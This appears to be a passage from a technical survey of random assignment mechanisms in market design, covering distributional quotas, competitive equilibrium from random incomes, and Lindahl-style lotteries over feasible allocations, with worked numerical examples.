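Ashlagi, Saberi and Shameli (2018), in *Assignment Mechanisms under Distributional Constraints*, apply a similar bound to random serial dictatorship. Schools may set floors and ceilings on the number of students from any collection of types. Deciding whether any assignment meets all of these limits is NP-complete, so Ashlagi and colleagues let the final assignment miss each one by up to the number of types.

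Their mechanism lets students choose schools in order, each from her own menu. Before each choice, a linear programme calculates how much of the student can fit at each school while the remaining students could still meet the quotas if they could be split between schools. Her menu includes every school where at least a fraction of her fits. If she chooses a school where only a fraction fits, the mechanism shifts the quotas to make room for the rest of her.

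For example, Ann, Bob and Carl come from three different neighbourhoods, and there are two schools. Each school must take at least one and at most two students from any two neighbourhoods together. The only table of probabilities that meets these rules gives everyone a one-half chance of each school. No actual assignment meets them, because one school always gets at most one student and so takes nobody from the other two neighbourhoods. Suppose Ann and Bob prefer the first school and Carl prefers the second. The rules leave only half a place for Ann at the first school. The mechanism gives her a full place anyway, raising that school's quotas on her type by a half and lowering those at the other school by a half. It does the same for Bob and Carl. All three get their first choice, and the only broken rule is that the second school should have taken Ann or Bob. The theorem allows errors of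 up to three students.

The mechanism is strategy-proof, and it places at least as many students as the best fractional table that meets the quotas. Even an efficient mechanism can place fewer. Suppose a school with 20 seats may take at most ten students of types 1 and 2 together, and at most ten of types 1 and 3 together. Ten students of type 1 would use up both quotas and leave ten seats empty, whereas ten of type 2 and ten of type 3 would fill the school.

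The guarantee assumes that every student prefers any school to none, which is more plausible for refugees or army cadets than for families with private schools nearby. Ashlagi and colleagues also adapt the eating rule to these quotas with the same limit on errors, but the adapted rule is not weakly strategy-proof.

### Treating some rules as goals

Ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 types, and a bound of 1,024 students is useless. *Approximate Random Allocation Mechanisms* (Akbarpour and Nikzad, 2020) avoids this problem by dividing the rules into hard constraints, which every draw must satisfy exactly, and goals, which draws need only approximately satisfy.

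The hard constraints still have to form a bihierarchy. Any other set of cells can be a goal if, in one of the two hierarchies, every hard set with more than one cell contains either all of the goal's cells or none of them. If each student must get exactly one school and the schools' capacities are strict, any part of a school's column can be a goal, so a school's quotas on sex, income and neighbourhood can overlap freely. A joint cap on the places one neighbourhood takes at two schools does not qualify, because the rows and the columns both split its cells. The designer can replace it with two goals, one per school, or treat the schools' capacities as goals too, since any set of cells can be a goal when the only hard constraints are on the students' rows.

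The condition comes from dependent rounding, which guarantees negative correlation only among cells that one hierarchy does not separate. This is enough for the Chernoff bounds to apply. The bound given earlier limits the chance that a goal's total $Z$ falls far below its mean $\mu$, and a similar one limits the chance of an excess:

$$\Pr\big(Z\ge(1+\delta)\mu\big)\le e^{-\mu\delta^2/3},\qquad 0\le\delta\le1 .$$

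Suppose a university has a ceiling of 300 on some group and the table fills it exactly. The chance that a draw admits 390 or more of the group is at most $e^{-9}$, about one in 8,000. If the university has 20 such ceilings, however much they overlap, the chance that any of them is exceeded by 30 per cent or more is at most 0.25 per cent.

The bound is much weaker for small groups. For a ceiling of 60, the bound on the chance of 72 or more students is 45 per cent. The true chance is much lower, because negative correlation also keeps the standard deviation at or below $\sqrt\mu$, which is about 8 students here and 17 for a ceiling of 300. The method in the 2013 footnote is still far better for the school with one pair of overlapping quotas, because it is never off by more than one student. Goals are useful when a large institution has many overlapping quotas.

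### Bundle values as goals

A goal can also be a weighted total, with weights between 0 and 1. If Ann's values are additive and scaled so that her favourite item is worth 1, the value of her bundle is a weighted total over her row. Akbarpour and Nikzad use such goals to keep the value of each person's bundle close to its expected value.

This can improve random serial dictatorship without changing anyone's chance of getting each item. Suppose ten people all value 400 items at 1 each, and the first person in the order may take as many as she likes. She takes all 400, and the other nine get none. Before the order is drawn, everyone has a one-tenth chance of each item, so each person expects 40 items. The designer can instead draw a new assignment from these probabilities, with each person's value as a goal. By the earlier bound on shortfalls, the chance that a particular person gets 20 or fewer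 items is then at most $e^{-5}$, about 0.7 per cent. With additive values, each person's expected value does not change, so the new draw creates no reason to misreport.

A quota on each row would do even better here, since everyone would get exactly 40. But with goals, one lottery can serve many sets of weights at once. The nested groups of Budish and colleagues control the value of Bob's bundle only by his own ranking. Goals also keep its value to Ann close to the average in the same draw, which limits how much she can envy him. The conditions on goals still apply. If Bob also has hard limits on parts of his row, such as one course per time slot, those limits split the row, and the bound covers only the separate parts.

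Nguyen and colleagues point out two other differences from their own theorem. Akbarpour and Nikzad's method needs additive values, so it can't handle a lecture that is worthless without its laboratory class, whereas the $k-1$ theorem allows any preferences over small bundles. The $k-1$ theorem's limit on misses also holds in every draw, while Akbarpour and Nikzad's holds only with high probability.

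### Trading one error for another

A designer may also want fairness between groups across the whole system. For example, students from each district should be equally likely to get a school they like. Cembrano, Moraga and Verdugo (2025), in *Near-feasible Fair Allocations in Two-sided Markets*, let agents belong to one group in each of $d$ *dimensions*, such as district, income and sex. They start from a fractional allocation that treats the groups fairly and round it to whole numbers. The designer chooses how far the result may deviate:

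- the total value of any group in dimension $\ell$ changes by less than $\alpha_\ell$ times the largest value any of its members can get from one bundle
- the number of units handed out of any item changes by less than $\delta$

If no agent needs more than $\omega$ units, such a rounding exists whenever

$$\frac12+\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}\frac{1}{\alpha_\ell+1}+\frac{\omega}{\delta+1}\;\le\;1 .$$

The proof uses a counting argument like the one behind the $k-1$ theorem. At each step, the procedure keeps a condition only while enough fractional entries remain to cause a large error. An agent's condition needs at least two fractional entries, a group's condition needs at least $\alpha_\ell+1$, and an item's condition needs fractional entries for at least $\delta+1$ units. Each fractional entry belongs to one agent and at most one group per dimension, and accounts for at most $\omega$ units. The left-hand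 side is therefore the largest possible number of conditions per fractional entry, and the procedure can always make progress while this number is at most one.

Under the formula, a smaller tolerance for schools requires larger ones for groups. Suppose each student needs one seat, there are three dimensions, and a student counts as 1 if she gets a school in her top three and 0 otherwise. Setting all the tolerances to 7 satisfies the condition exactly, since 1/2 + 3/8 + 1/8 = 1. If the expected totals are whole numbers, each school's total and each group's total are then off by at most six. If schools can be off by only two seats, $\delta$ must be 3, and the groups' tolerances rise to 11. In either case, the total number of seats handed out changes by less than two. For couples who want jobs together, with one dimension of groups, Cembrano and colleagues report errors of at most five for the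 groups and four for each employer, with at most two extra places overall.

This theorem guarantees that at least one good assignment exists, but not that a lottery over such assignments averages to the original table. Two students with the same fractions can therefore get different places without having had the equal chances that would make this fair ex ante.

### When a limit is truly hard

None of these methods helps if every limit is strict and the numbers are small. For example, a fire regulation may cap the number of people in a classroom, a single room can house only one student, and a kidney can go to only one patient.

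Courses can allow for small violations by holding seats in reserve. Merting suggests that in Munich one seat per group, rather than three, would be enough to make every group fit with high probability. His figures support this for any particular group, since only about 1 per cent of groups were two or more over, but not for the assignment as a whole. With one seat in reserve, an average of 0.71 groups per draw would still be too full, so a draw might not satisfy every limit. With two, the average falls to 0.07, so at least 93 per cent of draws would satisfy every limit if the pattern stayed the same.

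A reserve is impossible when there are only a few units of each item. In the opening example, setting aside one copy of each item would leave nothing to hand out. *The Generalized Random Priority Mechanism with Budgets* (Hashimoto, 2013) offers a different solution, in which every draw is feasible and nobody can gain by misreporting. According to Merting, the mechanism withholds a small share of all the items, and that share shrinks to zero as the market grows. The outcome can be close to efficient and envy-free, but only in large markets.

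In a small market with strict limits, the probabilities have to change. Merting mentions a method by Lavi and Swamy that scales down the whole table of probabilities until a lottery can produce them. For Ann, Bob and Carl, this means lowering each person's chance from one half to one third and picking one of them at random.

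## Random budgets at a single set of prices

When people want bundles, A-CEEI keeps envy small after the draw but can waste probability before it. Bundled probabilistic serial wastes no probability and is envy-free before the draw, but the draw can leave one person with everything and another with nothing. In *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, Thành Nguyen, Alexander Teytelboym and Shai Vardi combine the strengths of both in *competitive equilibrium from random incomes* (CERI). As in A-CEEI, people rank whole bundles and have budgets of artificial money. A-CEEI draws the budgets and then finds prices to fit them, whereas CERI finds one list of prices for all the budgets that people might draw, so the same prices apply to every assignment in the lottery.

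### From budgets to a lottery

The mechanism has four steps:

1. The designer chooses a probability distribution of budgets for each agent, and the agents rank the bundles.
2. For any list of prices, the designer works out which bundle each agent would buy at each possible budget. The chances of the budgets become the agent's chances of getting the bundles.
3. The designer looks for prices at which average demand matches supply.
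4. A lottery draws an assignment that matches the agents' chances.

Let $x_{ia}(p,b)$ be the number of units of item $a$ in the best bundle that agent $i$ can afford at prices $p$ with budget $b$. The prices $p^*$ in step 3 must satisfy

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[x_{ia}(p^*,b_i)\big]\le q_a \quad\text{for every item } a,\ \text{with equality whenever } p_a^*>0,$$

where the average is over the random budgets $b_i$.

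Ann and Bob's two diamonds and two rocks are a simple test, because no prices clear that market when budgets are exactly equal. Give each of them a budget between 1 and 1.02, with every amount equally likely. Let the big diamond cost 1.01, the small diamond 0.80, the pretty rock 0.20 and the ugly rock nothing. Both people then buy as follows:

| Budget | Probability | Best affordable pair | Cost |
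|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 or more | 1/2 | Big diamond, ugly rock | 1.01 |
| Less than 1.01 | 1/2 | Small diamond, pretty rock | 1.00 |

Each person wants each item half the time, so average demand for every item is exactly one.

If Ann and Bob drew their budgets separately, both would want the big diamond a quarter of the time. The lottery therefore uses a coin toss to decide who gets a budget in the upper half of the range from 1 to 1.02 and who gets one in the lower half. Each person's budget is still equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, and every item now goes to exactly one person.

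### Why suitable prices exist

The existence proof for A-CEEI has to smooth out sudden jumps in demand, which random budgets do automatically. If the price of the big diamond rises from 1.01 to 1.011, Ann's chance of buying it falls only from 50 to 45 per cent. Whenever budgets have a continuous distribution, average demand changes continuously with prices.

Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi use this to prove that a CERI exists. They adjust prices by excess demand, as in the proof for the pseudo-market. Average demand is now a continuous function of prices, so they can use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem instead of Kakutani's.

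A CERI may not exist if only a few budgets are possible. Spreading each possible budget evenly over a tiny range just above it guarantees that one exists.

### The draw

The purchases give a table of probabilities for whole bundles that respects every capacity on average. If no bundle has more than $k$ items, the $k-1$ theorem from the previous section provides a lottery that exceeds any item's capacity by at most $k-1$ units.

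After that lottery picks the bundles, Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi draw each person's budget from the range in which she would buy her bundle. If Ann gets the big diamond, for example, they draw her budget uniformly from between 1.01 and 1.02. In every draw, each person therefore has the best bundle that she can afford at the CERI prices. Her budget also keeps its original distribution overall, because the lottery gives her each bundle with the probability that she would have bought it under her original random budget.

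By the same cost argument as for the pseudo-market, no reallocation of the units handed out could then benefit someone without hurting someone else. This is a weak standard by itself, because an assignment that gave nobody anything would also meet it. The designer can limit shortfalls as well as excesses, but this doubles the possible error in each direction. With five courses per student, a course that is full on average could be eight seats over or eight seats short.

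### Why one list of prices prevents waste

In the earlier example with four agents and two items, agents 1 and 2 prefer a to b, and agents 3 and 4 prefer b to a. Random serial dictatorship sometimes gives b to agent 1 and at other times gives a to agent 3. This cannot happen at a single set of prices, because agent 1 buys b only when b is cheaper than a, and agent 3 buys a only when a is cheaper than b.

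A-CEEI has no such safeguard, because it computes new prices for every draw of budgets. When agents 1 and 2 have the largest budgets, a is more expensive and one of them gets b instead. When agents 3 and 4 have the largest budgets, b is more expensive and one of them gets a instead. Each set of prices suits its own draw, but agents could gain by trading their chances of a and b across draws. A CERI with budgets spread evenly between 1 and 1.04 prices both items at 1.02 and gives all four agents a one-half chance of their favourite.

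The argument works for bundles too. If an agent has some chance of a bundle, every bundle she prefers must cost more, or she would have bought it instead. Moving probability to better bundles therefore raises the average cost of what she receives, so, as in the pseudo-market, a better table would need more of some item that is already fully used. Every CERI is therefore ordinally efficient.

Conversely, every ordinally efficient table is a CERI for some choice of budgets. To prove this, Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi look for prices that meet two conditions. Any bundle that an agent prefers to one she might get must cost at least one token more, and any item that is not fully used must be free. These conditions are linear, so by Farkas' lemma either they have a solution or some non-negative weights combine them into a contradiction.

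Each weight is an amount of probability that an agent moves from a bundle to one she prefers, and together the moves use no more of any fully used item. If the moves are small enough, the leftover units cover any extra use of the other items, so the moves are a feasible improvement. An ordinally efficient table allows no such improvement, so suitable prices must exist. Each agent's budget is random. For example, if she gets a bundle with probability 0.3, her budget equals that bundle's cost with probability 0.3. With that budget, she can afford the bundle but nothing she likes better.

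A designer who wants ordinal efficiency can therefore focus on choosing budgets, which need not be equal. For example, food banks in the United States receive different amounts of artificial money because they serve different numbers of people.

Combe, Nora and Tercieux (2025), in *Dynamic assignment without money*, reached a similar result for people who need an item at each of several dates, such as teachers who hold a school post every year. Their model has so many agents that no individual affects the totals. Under a mild regularity assumption, the rules that are ordinally efficient and give everyone a reason to report their preferences truthfully are exactly those with a fixed price for each item at each date and one random budget per agent, drawn at the start. Agents can save part of their budget for later dates. Columbia Business School let students carry unspent points between semesters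 until recently, but Wharton's Course Match does not. Combe and colleagues show by example that expiring budgets are inefficient, while Course Match's designers argue that saving would make students' decisions harder.

### What ordinal efficiency leaves out

These results compare a table with all others that respect capacities on average, including those that no lottery could carry out exactly. The example that Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi use to show that A-CEEI can be inefficient with large bundles relies on such a table. There are 20 units of one good, and two agents each want 100 units or nothing. A-CEEI allows an error of at most 50 units here, so it gives nobody anything. A CERI gives each agent a one-tenth chance of 100 units, which uses 20 units on average and is better for both.

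But whenever someone wins, the assignment exceeds capacity by at least 80 units. Only the empty assignment stays within capacity in every draw, so the example counts against A-CEEI only if such a large excess is acceptable.

For courses, the two mechanisms are more similar than this example suggests. If students' budgets have a narrow spread and each course counts at most once in a schedule, CERI prices support at least one assignment that is as close to clearing the market as Budish proved possible for A-CEEI. In the Harvard example, that assignment is again at most 11.2 from clearing the market.

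### Two conditions for fairness

If everyone has the same distribution of budgets, the table is envy-free ex ante for any utilities that fit the rankings. Whatever budget Ann draws, she likes the bundle she buys at least as much as the one Bob would buy with the same budget. Since Bob's budget has the same distribution, her lottery stochastically dominates his in her ranking.

By the same argument as for A-CEEI, every draw is EF1 if the largest possible budget is at most $k/(k-1)$ times the smallest. Because prices are the same in every draw, the guarantee also holds across draws. With his bundle from one draw, Bob would not envy Ann's bundle from another once some single item was removed from hers.

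A designer can meet either condition without the other. Suppose there is one copy each of a and b. Ann ranks {a, b} first, then a, then b, while Bob ranks {a, b} first, then b, then a. Let each item cost 1:

| Budget of each person | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 or 0, with equal chances | Each has a one-half chance of both items |
| Between 1 and 1.02 | Ann always gets a and Bob always gets b |

Both results are ordinally efficient and envy-free ex ante. The first is the outcome of bundled probabilistic serial, which is not EF1 here because one person can get both items. The second needs no lottery. No eating rule can produce it, even if people eat at different speeds, because both people would start by eating {a, b}.

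### Eating speeds as budgets

Eating rules are a special case of CERI. When each person gets one item and the clock runs from 1 down to 0, the price of each item is the time when it runs out, and items that never run out are free. An item is available at time 0.4 only if its price is 0.4 or less, so what a person eats at that moment is what she would buy with a budget of 0.4. Her eating speed at each moment gives the probability density of the corresponding budget. If everyone eats at the same constant speed, every budget between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

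In the earlier example, Ann and Bob rank three items a, b, c, and Carl ranks them b, c, a. Under the eating rule, a runs out halfway through and b two thirds of the way through, so a costs 1/2, b costs 1/3 and c is free. Ann buys a if her budget is at least 1/2, b if it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and c otherwise. So she gets a, b and c with chances 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, the same as under the eating rule.

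With bundles, these prices can fail because several cheap items may together cost more than one expensive item. Prices therefore have to fall steeply from each item to the next to run out. If bundles have at most five items, the first item to run out can be priced at 1/6, the second at 1/36, the third at 1/216 and so on. Any five items that run out later then cost less than one item that ran out earlier. A person's possible budgets must fall just as steeply, far beyond the 25 per cent spread that EF1 allows for five items, so bundled eating cannot guarantee EF1.

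### CERI-S

*CERI-S* draws everyone's budget uniformly between 1 and $1+\epsilon$, for some $\epsilon$ below one divided by the number of items. In course allocation, where a student takes at most one seat per course, this range is always narrow enough for every draw to be EF1. The mechanism is also ordinally efficient and envy-free ex ante, and no draw exceeds any capacity by more than $k-1$.

Because it is envy-free ex ante, CERI-S is also strategy-proof in the large.

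### Making lies useless for everyone at once

Under strategy-proofness in the large, there is a limit to how much each person can gain by lying, but everyone might still gain a little. If even a small share of people lie as a result, the outcome may differ considerably from the theory's prediction.

Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi propose a stricter standard, *uniform strategy-proofness*. For every $\epsilon>0$, once the market is large enough, the probability that no one can gain by misreporting must be at least $1-\epsilon$, whatever the preferences and capacities. No one can gain if each person's truthful lottery stochastically dominates every lottery she could get by misreporting. The probability comes from the mechanism's own random choices, so the designer needs no assumptions about how preferences are distributed.

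Their *CERI-L* mechanism aims to meet this standard by making prices insensitive to any one report. It counts how many people report each ranking and rounds every count up to the next point on a grid with a random starting point. Suppose 1,040 people report the same ranking, the grid has steps of 600 and the random starting point is 250. The grid points are 0, 250, 850, 1,450 and so on, so the count becomes 1,450, and it would still be 1,450 if one person joined or left the group. The mechanism computes CERI prices for the rounded counts and the real capacities, and the real people buy at those prices. If no single report can change a rounded count, each person faces fixed prices and can do no better than report truthfully.

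A report can matter only if some count is within one of a grid point. With $n$ people and $\tau$ possible rankings, CERI-L uses steps of $\tau\sqrt n$, which keeps the chance of this below about $3/\sqrt n$, or 3 per cent for 10,000 people and 0.3 per cent for a million. The grid's starting points have to be random because, with a fixed grid, some counts would always lie next to a grid point.

This protection reduces efficiency, because the mechanism sets prices as if the extra people existed. With three items and one per person, there are six possible rankings. For 10,000 people, each step is 600 people, and rounding adds almost 1,800 imaginary people on average. They account for about 15 per cent of the demand used to set prices, and roughly the same proportion of scarce items goes unused. For a million people, the figure is under 2 per cent. Smaller steps waste less but make lies more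 likely to work, and with steps of 1, CERI-L becomes CERI-S. Rounding does not affect fairness, because everyone still faces the same prices and the same distribution of budgets.

The proof has a gap when a ranking is rare. Zero is always a grid point, so if only one person reports a ranking, its count rounds up from one to the random starting point, which may be several hundred. Telling the truth then adds hundreds of imaginary people who compete for her first choice. She can avoid them, wherever the grid falls, by reporting a common ranking that starts with the same item. The proof therefore works only if at least two people report every possible ranking, although the definition covers all preferences. Rounding zero up as well would remove the incentive to misreport, but it would add imaginary people for every ranking that nobody has.

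### The mechanisms side by side

The table below follows the comparison by Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi, with changes to the entries for Harvard's draft and an added column on capacities. "Envy-free ex ante" means envy-free before the lottery is drawn, for any utilities that fit the rankings.

| Mechanism | Ordinally efficient | Efficient ex post | Envy-free ex ante | EF1 in every draw | Strategy-proof | Possible excess over capacity |
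|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | None |
| Harvard's draft | No | Not always | No | If values are additive | No | None |
| A-CEEI | No | For units handed out | No | Yes | In the large | Limited for all items together |
| Bundled probabilistic serial | Yes | For units handed out | Yes | No | In the large | $k-1$ per item |
| CERI-S | Yes | For units handed out | Yes | Yes | In the large | $k-1$ per item |
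| CERI-L | In the limit | In the limit, for units handed out | Yes | Yes | Uniformly, if no ranking is rare | $k-1$ per item |

Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi list the draft as efficient ex post and not EF1, but both classifications depend on students' preferences. If values are additive and students are truthful, the draft always gives an EF1 assignment. The assignment can be inefficient, as it is when Bob picks first in the earlier example with one valuable item and three vouchers.

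### Limits in practice

The last column shows the drawback that accompanies the other advantages. A designer with strict capacities can hold units in reserve, as before, but need not reserve all $k-1$ from the start. She can lower the capacities step by step, recompute the CERI each time and stop when no assignment in the lottery exceeds the original capacities. Pricing whole bundles differently from the sum of their item prices could remove the excess, but Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi warn that such prices might complicate the mechanism, weaken its incentives and let people profit by trading probability shares.

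The large-market guarantees also require markets far larger than any school. Even when each person gets only one of ten items, there are 3,628,800 ways to rank the items, so almost all the people in CERI-L's calculation would be imaginary. CERI-S avoids this problem, but its guarantee of strategy-proofness in the large is as far from applying at realistic sizes as A-CEEI's.

A-CEEI has also been used at Wharton and tested in simulations, while CERI has not. Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi expect CERI to perform well because it improves on both A-CEEI and bundled eating in theory, but they leave tests on real data and algorithms for finding its prices to future work.

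## Lotteries over exactly feasible allocations

Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova open their 2026 paper with an example in which two students live in two single rooms, A and B, for four years. The first student spends all four years in A or all four in B, with equal probability. The second moves every year, in the order A, B, A, B or B, A, B, A, also with equal probability. Each room has one occupant on average in every year, so the probabilities respect the capacities. But no lottery over feasible allocations can produce them, because whichever room the first student keeps, the second has to spend all four years in the other one.

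If the designer drew the two sequences separately, the students would end up in the same room in two of the four years. The $k-1$ theorem allows that kind of excess, and CERI relies on it, but a single room has no spare bed to hold in reserve. To meet every capacity exactly, a designer cannot set each person's probabilities separately.

### Pricing the constraints that bind

One approach is to list the permitted pure assignments and take all their weighted averages. By definition, a lottery over permitted assignments can carry out every probability table in this set, whether or not the constraints form a bihierarchy. Echenique, Miralles and Zhang (2019), in *Constrained Pseudo-market Equilibrium*, describe the set by inequalities and build a market on it, with a price on each inequality that involves more than one person.

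In the earlier example, Ann, Bob and Carl each want a different pair of the items a, b and c. Any draw can serve only one of them, so their chances can add up to at most one. This limit is separate from the items' capacities. If the limit has a price of 3 and everyone has a budget of 1, each person buys a one-third chance of their pair. Each item is then used only two thirds of the time, so its own price is zero.

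In general, each inequality $c$ has the form $\sum_{i,a} w^c_{ia}x_{ia}\le r_c$, with coefficients that are never negative. If its price is $p_c$, agent $i$ pays

$$p_{ia}=\sum_c w^c_{ia}\,p_c$$

for a whole probability share of item $a$. The equilibrium conditions are those of the generalized pseudo-market, with inequalities in place of courses, except that the rows together must form a table in the set. Echenique, Miralles and Zhang prove that an equilibrium exists that is efficient among all the tables a lottery can carry out. Two people whom the constraints treat identically face identical prices, so neither envies the other. People whom the constraints treat differently may pay different prices and may envy one another.

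A price on a minimum would have to be negative, so the market replaces minimums with the ceilings they imply, as the 2026 eating rule for minimums does. If ten doctors must fill posts in three regions, with at least two in each, no region can take more than six and no two regions together can take more than eight. When a popular region's ceiling binds, its price rises and some doctors choose the other regions, until every minimum is met. The ceilings do not distinguish between doctors, so nobody envies anybody else. The method assumes that everyone prefers every post to no post, and it fails if a minimum can be met only by people who would rather have no post.

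The same idea works for roommates. Suppose Ann would most like to live with Carl, Carl with Bob, and Bob with Ann, and that all three prefer any roommate to living alone. No pairing is stable, because one of the pair would rather live with the student left alone, who would accept. Every pair gives one student their favourite roommate and the other their second choice, so the chances of living with a favourite, added across the three students, cannot exceed one. The same limit applies to second choices. Echenique, Miralles and Zhang price the first limit at 2 and the second at 1. With a budget of 1, each student buys a one-third chance of each roommate and otherwise lives alone. If the three outcomes are worth 2, 1 and 0 to her, she can afford nothing better.

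Budgets can also reflect what people already have, such as a room from last year. Hylland and Zeckhauser found that an equilibrium may not exist if people's only income is the value of these possessions. Adding a little artificial money ensures that one exists, and if the amount is small enough, everyone ends up at least almost as well off as they started.

### Eating without getting stuck

The market needs cardinal values. *The vigilant eating rule* (Aziz and Brandl, 2022) uses only rankings and extends the eating algorithm to almost any set of permitted tables. Each agent steadily raises her guaranteed probability of getting an item from her top group. When she cannot raise it further without breaking a constraint or someone else's guarantee, she moves to her next group.

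Ann, Bob and Carl's guarantees rise together and stop at one third. Under bundled probabilistic serial, which checks only average capacities, they reach one half. In the dormitory, suppose the first student's favourite is to stay in A every year and the second's is A, B, A, B. The students can never both get their favourites, so both guarantees rise to one half. A coin toss then decides which student gets a favourite, and the other lives in whichever room is free each year.

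The result is ordinally efficient among the permitted tables. If the set of permitted tables contains all averages of its members, agents with the same ranking and the same constraints also get the same lottery. Shende's rule looks ahead in a similar way but requires linear constraints. The vigilant rule needs only a closed and bounded set, so it can handle *stable* assignments, in which nobody prefers an item held by someone with a lower priority for it. When every item ranks all the agents strictly, the rule coincides with the deferred acceptance algorithm that Gale and Shapley published in 1962. Aziz and Brandl show that no rule that is efficient among stable assignments can also be weakly strategy-proof.

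One person can envy another even when both have the same constraints. In the dormitory example, the first student gets AAAA or BABA over the four years and the second gets BBBB or ABAB, each with probability 1/2. If the first student values AAAA at 10, BABA at 0, BBBB at 9 and ABAB at 5, her own lottery is worth 5 to her and the second student's is worth 7.

### How many inequalities there are

Aziz and Brandl's rule is fast if a manageable number of linear inequalities describes the permitted tables. The number matters just as much for a market that has to price the inequalities, and it grows quickly. Floors on regions imply a ceiling for every group of regions, and Japan's 47 prefectures form about 140 trillion groups. For roommates, Edmonds showed in 1965 that the description needs a limit for every odd-sized group, because $2r+1$ people can form at most $r$ pairs. With 21 students, there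 are more than a million such groups.

These two lists are at least known. For course schedules, Echenique, Miralles and Zhang write that the set has no easy description. Their theorem still guarantees prices, but the designer would first have to use the permitted assignments to work out which inequalities to price.

### The lottery as a public good

In the dormitory, one student's sequence determines the other's. Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova therefore treat the whole lottery over pure assignments as a public good, which everyone shares even though each person cares only about her own part of it. Economists have long used *Lindahl equilibrium* for such goods. Each person faces a personal price, and at those prices everyone chooses the same amount of the good.

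Here each agent $i$ has a price $p_i(x)$ for every complete pure assignment $x$, and a lottery costs its average price. A lottery $\pi$, prices and incomes $w_i$ form a Lindahl equilibrium if two conditions hold. First, $\pi$ is the best lottery that each agent can afford, and the cheapest among those she likes equally well:

$$\pi \text{ maximises } \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[u_i]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[p_i]\le w_i .$$

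Second, no other lottery over feasible assignments would bring in more money in total:

$$\pi \text{ maximises } \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_i p_i\Big].$$

Suppose the first student wants to stay put and the second wants to move every year, and each values their preferred pattern at 1 and anything else at 0. Either both stay put or both move. Each student has an income of one half and faces a price of 1 for their preferred pattern and 0 for the other. Each can afford a one-half chance of their preferred pattern, so both choose the same coin toss between the two patterns. Either pattern brings in 1 in total.

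Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova prove that every efficient lottery is a Lindahl equilibrium for some prices and incomes. Each person's price for an assignment is its value to her times a fixed weight, and her income is the cost of the chosen lottery at those prices. A lottery in which both students stay put 90 per cent of the time is also an equilibrium, with incomes of 0.9 and 0.1. Because the prices and incomes are set to fit a lottery that has already been chosen, requiring an equilibrium does not ensure that the lottery is fair.

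Envy-freeness also allows a lottery in which both students stay put every time, since they always have the same pattern and neither could gain by swapping.

### Fixing the budgets first

Gul and Pesendorfer (2025), in *Pseudo Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule*, set the budgets before looking for prices. With equal budgets, the coin toss is the only equilibrium outcome in the dormitory problem. Their main theorem connects these equilibria to John Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains relative to having no agreement. The set of equilibrium outcomes is wider but always includes Nash's solution, with budgets as bargaining weights. If there is one prize and people care only about winning it, each person's chance equals her share of the total budget.

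This kind of market can handle items that are worth more together. Suppose Ann needs both a and b, Bob needs only one, and either will do, and each has a budget of one half. If each item costs one half, Bob buys an item for certain, and Ann buys a one-half chance of the pair. Demand equals supply on average, but Bob always gets an item, so Ann can never get both.

No item prices work. Gul and Pesendorfer show that any equilibrium with equal budgets would have to give Ann and Bob a one-half chance each. For Ann's chance to be one half, the pair would have to cost 1, but then one of the items would cost at most one half, and Bob could buy it outright. Personal prices for whole assignments solve the problem. If Ann's price is 1 for the assignment that gives her both items, and Bob's price is 1 for any assignment that gives him something, each gets a one-half chance.

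But equal budgets do not guarantee envy-freeness when prices are personal. Another of their examples has two goods, A and B. Ann values A at 3 and B at 2, while Bob values A at 2 and B at 1. Tossing a coin for who gets which good is an equilibrium, but so is always giving A to Bob and B to Ann. Ann's price for A is 3/4 and Bob's is 1/2, so with equal budgets only Bob can afford to get A with certainty, and Ann envies him.

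There can also be many equilibria with the same budgets. In Gul and Pesendorfer's example of three colleagues choosing between two office sites, the chance of choosing the first site can be anything from 33 to 42 per cent.

The greatest practical obstacle is the number of prices. Ten students can be assigned to ten single rooms over four years in about $1.7\times10^{26}$ ways, and each student would need a personal price for every one. Gul and Pesendorfer concede that their market may be too unwieldy to use. For roommates, they prove that pricing each student's possible partners is enough, so nobody has to consider complete matchings.

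### Why a fair and efficient lottery exists

Cole and Tao (2019), in *On the Existence of Pareto Efficient and Envy-Free Allocations*, proved that some lottery over feasible assignments is both envy-free and efficient ex ante. The result holds for any values, even when some items are worth more together. Its only condition is that a permitted assignment must still be permitted after any two people swap bundles. Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova prove a similar result with a new argument, and their lottery also treats people with the same values alike.

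The proof sorts people into $q$ *types* by their values and gives each type a positive welfare weight. It then links weights and lotteries in both directions:

1. Given the weights, choose a lottery that maximises the weighted sum of everyone's expected value. Because every weight is positive, this lottery is efficient.
2. Given a lottery, put as much weight as possible on the types that envy others most, counting only envy above a small threshold $\varepsilon$. Every other type keeps a tiny minimum weight $\eta$.

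Kakutani's fixed-point theorem provides weights and a lottery that each follow from the other. If some type still envied another by more than $\varepsilon$, a type with the most envy would have a weight of at least $1/q$. Starting from that type, we can trace a path by moving from each type to one it envies. The path cannot contain a cycle, because the types in the cycle could pass their lotteries around it and raise the weighted sum. The path must therefore end at a type that envies nobody, whose weight is $\eta$.

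But weights cannot fall that far along the path. Let $M$ be the largest value any bundle can have. If one type envies the next, exchanging small amounts of their lotteries gains the first type more than $\varepsilon$ per unit and costs the second at most $M$. The weighted sum is already at its maximum, so the first type's weight must be less than $M/\varepsilon$ times the second's. After at most $q-1$ steps, the final weight is therefore still above

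$$\frac1q\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{M}\Big)^{q-1}.$$

Choosing $\eta$ below this number gives a contradiction, so no type envies another by more than $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, a sequence of these lotteries converges to one that has no envy and is still efficient.

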